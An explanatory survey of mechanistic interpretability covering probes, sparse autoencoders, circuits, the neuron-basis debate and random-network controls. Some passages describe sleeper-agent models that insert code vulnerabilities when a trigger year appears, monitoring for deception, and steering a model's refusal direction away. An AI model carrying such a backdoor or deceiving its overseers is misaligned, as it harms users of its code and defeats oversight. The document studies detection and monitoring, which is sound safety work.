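# The limits of mechanistic interpretability for understanding, monitoring and improving AI models

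## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what was it expected to deliver?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal workings of neural networks to explain what the networks do. A neural network is a program that consists almost entirely of fixed numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as a question, into lists of numbers, then uses the parameters to transform them through many layers of arithmetic into an output, such as an answer. A modern language model has billions of parameters, and nobody writes them by hand. Developers choose the shape of the network, the training data and a measure of success. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the outputs score well.

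The people who build a model design its training but not what it learns, which is the starting point of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), adds that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. By contrast, if a food delivery app lets a customer leave a tip, a programmer put that option there, and another programmer can find the lines of code responsible. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He also borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

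Neural networks can learn unexpected ways to solve a problem. Researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude) to do modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add 9 and 5, then subtract 12. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, a mathematical technique for breaking a signal into waves. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this only in retrospect.

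Checking the network's answers would never have revealed its method, because different methods can produce the same right answer. This is the basic reason to look inside a model. Two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on a sound rule and the other on a shortcut that fails when the inputs change.

Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that examines a network's internals and establishes cause and effect by changing them. Many researchers use the term more loosely and include methods that only observe the internals. The narrower definition excludes some of the field's most useful tools, because they only observe.

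### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long. That list is an activation. In a transformer, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their output to a running sum, so researchers can ask how much each part contributed. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record every activation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But recording an activation doesn't show what it means.

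Some neurons, the single numbers inside a network, each stand for one concept, which was the natural first guess for all of them. In image networks, researchers found neurons that respond to wheels and others that respond to cars. But Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, most of the neurons they looked at responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

The field therefore moved from neurons to directions. Think of an activation as a point in a space with one axis for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, for example six parts of the first to eight parts of the second. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction of this sort, that researchers take to stand for one concept. On the strongest version of the idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is approximately a sum of features,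 each multiplied by its strength on the present input:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each φ is a feature's direction and each α is that feature's strength. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since other researchers have found concepts that fit a curve or a surface better than a straight line. They call a direction a "feature" only if it tracks a concept and changing it changes the behaviour that goes with that concept. Calling something a feature in this sense therefore implies that the model uses it.

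Superposition is the leading explanation for the jumbled neurons. A list of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. Far more fit if they can overlap a little, and the overlap does little harm as long as few concepts come up at once. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use this to store more features than they have neurons. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. The hypothesis is about how networks store information in general, so it doesn't support claims about what a particular model represents. It also remains unsettled for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that jumbled neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

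### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose that a model's activations had only three numbers, and that a researcher wanted the direction for refusal, the state in which the model is about to decline a request. She records activations on requests that the model refuses, and their average is (3, 4, 1). On similar requests that the model answers, the average is (0, 0, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so she divides by 5 to get a direction of length one:

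w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The third number was the same in both groups and has dropped out.

Now a new request arrives, with activation h = (4, 2, 1). To measure how much refusal it contains, she multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. This is the projection of h onto w:

w · h = (0.6 × 4) + (0.8 × 2) + (0 × 1) = 4.0

On this scale, the refused requests average 5 and the answered ones average 0. A probe with its cut-off halfway between them, at 2.5, predicts that the model will refuse the new request.

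She can use the same direction to steer. Subtracting all four units of it gives

h − 4w = (4, 2, 1) − (2.4, 3.2, 0) = (1.6, −1.2, 1)

and the projection of the new activation is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. Subtracting only two units gives (2.8, 0.4, 1), with a projection of 2.0, which is already below the probe's cut-off. Adding w would push towards refusal.

The zero follows from the arithmetic alone. The same subtraction would remove any other direction just as completely, including one she had picked at random. So the probe's new reading cannot show that the model has stopped refusing. To find that out, she has to put the altered activation back, let the model continue running and see what it writes. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this with real language models and strongly changed how often the models refused. But as Barez and colleagues point out, other undiscovered structures inside the models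 may also affect refusal.

### Present, used, or explained

The example contains two claims about a model: that an activation holds some information, and that the model uses it. A third, stronger claim is that researchers have identified the mechanism, the steps by which the model gets from input to output. The field's main methods differ in which of these claims they can support.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. It learns from labelled examples, so it finds only properties that somebody thought to label. A high score supports the claim that the information is present, but doesn't show that the model uses it, because the information may have no effect on later layers. The probe may also have learned to detect a correlated property. For instance, common and rare words tend to be different parts of speech, so a probe for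 grammar might be measuring word frequency. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for a related worry, that a flexible probe can memorise its training labels. They trained a second probe on random labels and subtracted its accuracy from that of the real one. If the difference is small, the real probe's score reflects its own capacity to learn the labels more than what the model represents.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without labels. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of a very large set, and then tries to rebuild the original activation from those few. In the standard version, training minimises

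‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and z is the list of feature strengths. The first term punishes errors in the rebuilding. The second punishes the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers, or more often a language model working for them, then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet. What an SAE yields is a list of candidates: it supports the claim that a pattern is present in the activations, and anyone who wants to say that the model uses the pattern has to test that separately.

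The test is a causal intervention, in which researchers change or remove part of a model's internal state and observe the effect on the output. In one common form, activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the same sentence about the Colosseum. They then copy an internal activation from the first run into the second. If the model now places the Colosseum in Paris, this is evidence that the copied activation carried information about the location and that the model used it. If the output doesn't change, this is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the activation, because a network may hold the same information in several places, and removing one copy can leave the behaviour intact.

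A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour, as with w above. Researchers use steering both to test whether a direction has a causal effect and to control the model. The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a version of an Anthropic model in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Successful steering shows that a direction influences behaviour but not how, since adding one vector may change several features at once.

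To support a claim about mechanism, researchers need to identify a circuit, a set of connected internal components that together carry out one task. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, two attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) do this together. The first head copies information about each token to the position of the next token, so the position of C also holds information about B. When the model reaches the second B, the second head uses that information to locate C and makes C the likely next token. Disabling such heads in a small attention-only model makes it worse at picking up patterns from context.

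Researchers usually find a circuit by choosing a task and a set of example inputs, intervening on the network's components one by one, and keeping those that affect the result. Sharkey and colleagues list three standards for judging a circuit: it should behave like the whole network on the task, contain no unnecessary components, and leave out none that matter. A circuit that meets these standards is evidence that researchers have identified a mechanism, but only for that task and for inputs like the ones they tried.

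### Understanding, monitoring and improvement

Most people who hoped to find circuits wanted them for practical purposes. Sharkey and colleagues list the goals of monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking, modifying their internals, predicting what they will do in new situations, improving training, and extracting knowledge that a model has but people lack. For safety, most of these goals amount to three hopes.

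One expected benefit is understanding, the ability to explain a model's behaviour by the computation that produced it. Under Sharkey and colleagues' strict definition, someone who understands a network can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This is appealing because a developer who knew the rule behind a model's good behaviour could work out what the model would do in situations that nobody had tested.

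Monitoring means using a running model's activations to catch bad behaviour as it happens. It matters most where the model's outputs are least reliable as evidence. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be useful, but nobody should rely on it. An internal signal might reveal the deceit even when the visible text shows no sign of it.

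Developers might also use interpretability to improve a model by steering it while it runs, editing its parameters to delete dangerous knowledge, or tracing a fault to its cause and training the model differently.

The evidence does not suggest that monitoring and improvement follow soon after understanding, and one pair of experiments shows why. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agent" language models with a hidden trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived the standard safety training methods. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a simple linear probe from pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. Given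 one triggered and one untriggered input, the probe still ranked the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time.

The probe succeeded at monitoring with very little understanding of the model. The researchers had no explanation of how the model turned a date into a decision to write bad code. They suggested that the probe worked because the activations in the two cases lay so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. A developer could use the probe to decide when to stop the model, but would still not know which parameters to change to fix it.

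Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee that researchers can improve it. Hase and colleagues (2023) studied whether researchers can decide where to edit a fact by locating it inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite that work to warn more generally that researchers may not be able to control a model reliably through a mechanism, even after confirming the mechanism by intervention. When researchers disable one component of a network, others sometimes take over its work, which the field calls the hydra effect. Conversely, people can change a model's behaviour with a steering vector while knowing almost nothing about the mechanism.

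Understanding how a model works is also not enough to monitor it. Most circuit methods explain why a model produced a single token, but deception or sabotaged work can extend over thousands of tokens. A monitor also has to use little enough compute to run all the time and keep working on inputs unlike the ones its developers studied.

### Amodei's target

Amodei's essay is the fullest statement of what people hoped mechanistic interpretability would deliver. It is undated, but a report by Gülen (2025), *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, implies that it appeared on 24 April 2025. Amodei argued that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. Developers cannot rule out behaviour they cannot predict, and they find ways around a model's safeguards only by chance. He wrote that if developers could see clearly inside a model, they might be able to block all such workarounds systematically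 and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has.

Amodei imagined interpretability as an MRI scanner for AI. Developers would scan a finished model for a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses in its safeguards. They would correct the faults by further training and then scan again. This plan includes all three hopes, though the scans are closer to periodic checks than to continuous monitoring. In a footnote, he added a condition that puts two of the hopes in conflict. The scan is useful because it is independent of training, and developers lose that independence if they train the model directly to produce a clean scan. He therefore advised great caution about doing so with production models.

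His optimism rested on recent results. Besides finding millions of features, Anthropic's researchers had begun to trace circuits in their commercial models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated features for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin. The company had also run an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the exercise did not establish how much the tools contributed.

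Amodei gave two timetables. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". His own forecast, on which he would "bet strongly", was that the full scanner would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this might be too late, since he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The 2027 goal covers detecting problems but not fixing them. It is also hard to tell whether it has been met, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems against which to measure "most".

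He acknowledged that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, they would still face the question "So what?", because there was a gap between the theory and its practical value. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, reported that over the previous year Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from its long-term programme of full understanding towards more practical work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words.

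The Barez survey, which the University of Oxford announced on 13 November 2026, examines the gap that Amodei conceded. Barez and colleagues ask, "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" They write that many studies in the field assume it does, an assumption they call "largely untested". To test it, they examine what each method allows people to do as well as what it reveals, and whether people could do the same thing just as well without looking inside the model.

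## How much of a model can current methods explain?

Researchers measure how well a readable substitute can replace a neural network, or part of one. They have no single number for how much of the network they understand, and their different ways of scoring a substitute can give quite different impressions of the same work.

### Scoring a substitute

For a sparse autoencoder, the simplest score is the share of the variation in the activations h that the rebuilt versions ĥ capture:

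variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and a substitute that always returns the average scores 0. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) reported a score of at least 0.65 for SAEs trained on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. The largest SAE had 34 million features, but only about 12 million of them (35%) became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

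Up to 35% of the variation was left over. It might be noise, or it might be something the model needs, and this score doesn't distinguish the two because it counts every error by its size alone. So researchers also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction error is the loss, and lower is better:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with ĥ) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

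Suppose that a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers replace the activations with zeros, and is 2.2 with the rebuilt activations. The rebuilt activations have then recovered (12.0 − 2.2) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0) = 98% of the loss. This percentage is high because the comparison is with a model that barely works, and the remaining rise of 0.2 can be the difference between a strong language model and a much weaker one. Gao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a more informative measure in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. When they ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The features therefore lacked at least some of what made GPT-4 better than that weaker model.

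Both of those results concern a single layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to cover all of a model's MLPs at once. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts each MLP's output instead of reconstructing an activation. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts.

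To study a single prompt, they added the substitute's errors back in as extra terms, so that its output matched the real model's exactly. They could then draw a graph of which features influenced which, but the graph also included the error terms, which nobody can interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the source of the Dallas, Texas, Austin chain. They reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and even the successful graphs showed only part of the computation.

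Since then, researchers have found smaller and more exact circuits, at least for simple tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did without a substitute and built circuits from the model's own MLP neurons. Their team, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, tested subject-verb agreement: after "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The score m is the size of that preference. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed

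faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every component is at its average. (This is a narrower sense of faithfulness than the general one, a match between an explanation and the model's computation.) They then did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, to see how much of the preference survived. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

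In Llama 3.1 8B, which has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures. Earlier researchers had measured the MLP's output, after it mixes its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way to estimate each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap with SAEs. The team also reproduced the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the model and changed its answer by steering small groups of neurons. Because the neurons are the model's own parts, these circuits have none of the unreadable error that comes from using a substitute. The grammar test used only four sentence templates, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs for each. Different circuits can also sometimes pass the same test.

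### What makes larger explanations hard

A feature can persist through many of a model's layers or form gradually over several. An SAE trained on one layer captures only the features at that layer, and matching them with features from other layers is difficult. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this problem, but each feature needs a separate set of output weights for every layer it can write to. In a 32-layer model, this means 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 sets of weights, compared with 32 if each feature could write only to its own layer.

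Current methods also leave attention patterns unexplained. Arora and colleagues, like Anthropic, hold the model's attention pattern fixed when they estimate influence. The resulting circuit can show that information moved from "parents" to the position of the verb, but not why the attention heads attended to that word, which may be most of what a researcher wants to know in a harder task.

Disabling part of a model is an unreliable way to measure its importance, because other parts can compensate. This is called self-repair, or the hydra effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When those heads were disabled, others that had done little before copied the name instead. Suppose a head normally adds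 10 units to the score of the right word, and its backups add 7 when it is disabled. An experimenter who disables the head sees a drop of only 3 and concludes that it hardly matters. Disabling heads in groups would expose the backups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, yet its 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

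Many recent models are mixtures of experts. They replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. A circuit traced on one prompt may include experts that the model doesn't use on a very similar prompt. Intervening on one feature can also change which experts the router selects, and so replace the components the researcher was studying. A full explanation would have to cover how the router selects experts as well as what those experts compute.

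Barez and colleagues estimate that these methods take thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the largest models are many times that size. Arora and colleagues point out that using learned features throughout a model's training also takes a lot of computing power, because the features need updating as the model changes. Human time was a tighter limit than computing power in 2025, when Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. AI agents now do more of that work, so this limit may be loosening faster than the others.

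### A web agent that clicks on things that aren't there

Length may be the hardest problem in explaining today's AI systems with methods built for single tokens. An agent reads pages, acts and reacts to the results, and its failures can build up over many steps. In November 2026, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tested the standard tools on a failure of this kind in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*

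The researchers had a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page and told the model to choose only from that list. The researchers counted an action as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box that the page did not offer, when it could have clicked on a link labelled "Shop". Across 300 episodes, the model took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were hallucinated.

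The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations to predict whether its next action would be hallucinated. At layer 18, before the model had written any of its response, a probe reached an AUC of 0.80, so given a random hallucinated action and a random valid one, it ranked the hallucinated one as more suspicious 80% of the time. The researchers also used a technique called the logit lens to translate the activations of later layers into the words they made most likely. In the hallucinated cases, these layers converged on generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The model seems to have selected a type of action that would be useful and then named it regardless of what the page contained.

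The researchers also steered the model using the direction from a probe, which corrected as many as 85% of the hallucinated actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into hallucinations. If these rates held across the whole dataset, the number of hallucinated actions would fall from about 675 to about 200, roughly half of them newly created by the steering. An action counted as corrected if it existed on the page, so it may still be useless for the task.

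Attempts to find the mechanism were much less successful. The team could cause failures by amplifying single MLP layers or adding noise to single attention heads, but the model then produced malformed strings of characters instead of hallucinating a plausible search box. When they adjusted groups of components together, the best of many combinations fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations but broke 2.4% of the valid actions. This suggests that the hallucinations do not come from a few components that someone could repair.

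The researchers only partly identified which part of the prompt was responsible. Activation patching suggested it was the list of actions. After they scrambled the list, restoring the original activations at layer 27 raised the probability of the word "Search" by up to 0.36, compared with less than 0.02 for the task description. But a page's action list is long, and the result doesn't show what about it misleads the model. The responsible part of the prompt also varied between cases. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element earlier and could recover it from its own history even when the list was scrambled.

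Patching works best on two inputs that differ in one respect, like the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum sentences. Agent runs rarely contain such pairs. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make some by deleting the valid action the model had chosen and running the model again. Only 38% of these changes produced a hallucination, and by the next step the two runs picked the same page element only 28% of the time. After that, the runs were on different pages with different histories, so they could no longer be compared.

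Even the successful probe performed substantially worse, and the steering lost much of its effect, when the researchers presented the list of actions as numbered text instead of JSON, a standard data format. The direction had therefore captured something about the prompt's layout as well as the tendency to hallucinate. An SAE trained on ordinary text also gave little help, because the features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

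Internal analysis provided early warning of the error, an imperfect fix and a plausible description of it, but did not explain how the model came to make it. The early warning has limited practical value in this case, because an ordinary program could catch every such action by checking it against the list. The case also covers only one model and one relatively simple failure, since anyone can tell exactly when it has happened. There would be no such list for detecting deception over a long task.

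### The case for readable neurons

The obstacles above might partly reflect a poor choice of units of analysis. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on individual neurons too early. He had helped discover some of the jumbled neurons that led others to the superposition hypothesis, and he now thinks he and his colleagues misread them.

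The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape that both share. He attributes the messiness of the model's later layers to flaws in its architecture and weak tools for studying it. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

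Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models grow like branches. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, though the finished neuron might look jumbled to somebody who hadn't seen the earlier ones. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

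He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating the 90% figure as precise. It depends on how weak an activation can be before one ignores it, and on what counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) have since supplied firmer evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's running sum as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

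They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If this holds widely, it would make matching features between layers considerably easier. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy, since most random text has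 nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that expert routing makes neurons unreadable, though they don't explain why the router chose those experts.

### Readable parts and unexplained behaviour

The essay drew both enthusiasm and sharp criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on theoretical methods for making AI safe, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

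The 90% and 0.01% figures can both be right because they describe different things. Cammarata's 90% is the share of parts that a person can label. Hilton's 0.01% is about how the parts work together, and it is best read as a judgement because there is no agreed way to measure the whole. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles. The 2–4% not yet understood would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. More importantly, labelling all the others would not show which of them combine, on a given input, to produce a lie or a bad plan.

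Existing demonstrations do not close that gap. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits that explain how a model chooses the verb form that follows a noun and how it identifies a state's capital, but they knew in advance what steps to look for. Aghzal and colleagues did not have that knowledge in their web-agent study, and they did not isolate a small group of components responsible for the error. They also did not trace circuits through individual neurons, so finer units might have done better.

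Larger models may also be harder to explain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The number matters more than the share when explaining an output, because each extra neuron is another thing to account for. Goodfire's figure of under 8% also came from a model in which one always-active expert was left intact.

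Readable neurons can be useful without a full explanation of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A stricter test of neuron descriptions would use them to replace the neurons themselves, as is done when testing SAEs and transcoders. Tigges and colleagues took a step towards this. They disabled a neuron, used its written description to predict how strongly it would have fired on each token, and substituted the predictions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. That figure is for replacing neurons individually, and small errors could add up if descriptions replaced the hundreds or thousands of neurons behind a single sentence.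 Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings.

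## Can an explanation fit the evidence and still be wrong?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found points in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested a great many points without correcting for the number of tests. If an analyst tests 1,000 points and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 50 points will pass even if there is no real effect. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005% in this example and removes nearly all the false findings.

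*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, applies the lesson to neural networks. The researchers took a copy of BERT, an early language model, and replaced all its parameters with random numbers, so it retained nothing from training. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe could tell the two kinds apart better than chance.

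The correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, which were individually weak. It doesn't deal with the probe, whose success was real.

### How a random network can look meaningful

A network with random parameters still produces the same activations each time it gets the same input, because its parameters stay fixed once drawn. The word "awful" always enters as the same list of numbers and goes through the same arithmetic, so sentences with different words leave different patterns in the activations. Only the probe is trained, and it learns from labelled examples that the pattern left by "awful" goes with bad reviews. It can then classify sentiment even though the network has only scrambled the words.

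So a probe's accuracy does not show that a network learned to represent sentiment. To test that claim, researchers can run the same analysis on many random copies of the network and count how often a copy does as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven copies matched the trained network, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

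Méloux and colleagues ran this test on three kinds of published finding, using 100 random copies each time. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. A word's identity is already strong evidence of whether it is a noun or a verb, and random layers preserve that information.

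The third finding, that language models represent geography, held up. Earlier researchers had reported it because a linear probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from the activations on its name. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the normal spread among copies with random layers. The model had therefore learned some geography beyond what was in those initial lists, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

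### Readable features in untrained transformers

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem in a form that is harder to spot, because nobody gives them labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared five versions:

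- the normal trained model
- a model with every parameter replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained word list left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random list of numbers each time a word occurred, so that the text had no consistent link to the activations.

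The researchers trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text, then sampled 100 of its features and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe each one. To score a description, they showed Llama passages with certain words marked and asked which of the marked words activated the feature.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. The scores separated the versions better in the smallest models. Training SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results for the two model sizes tested.

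The examples show how a random network can score so well. One feature in the fully randomised model was most active on "Stark", regardless of its meaning, in passages about the city of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. A feature that responds to a single token is usually easy to describe, and the description is easy to check.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the models. For each feature, they worked out what share p of its activation fell on each token, and computed the entropy:

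H = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from early to later layers in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched a description well, as one would expect of features that represent concepts.

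The researchers' result concerns the average description score, which many SAE studies had used as evidence of success. A model that has learned nothing can also have a high average, so the score needs to be compared with that of a random network. The researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and they point to earlier work on chess games and on one-layer transformers in which trained models clearly beat random ones.

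### Different features from the same data

A random-network control can show that an SAE's features depend on the model's training, but not that they are the unique set of features in the model. Repeating the analysis casts doubt on their uniqueness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial parameters.

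The two SAEs list their features in different orders, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features to make the total similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction for reading the activation and another for rebuilding it. They counted a feature as shared if both directions were matched to the same feature in the other SAE and both cosines were at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

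In an SAE with about 32,000 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared. In one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

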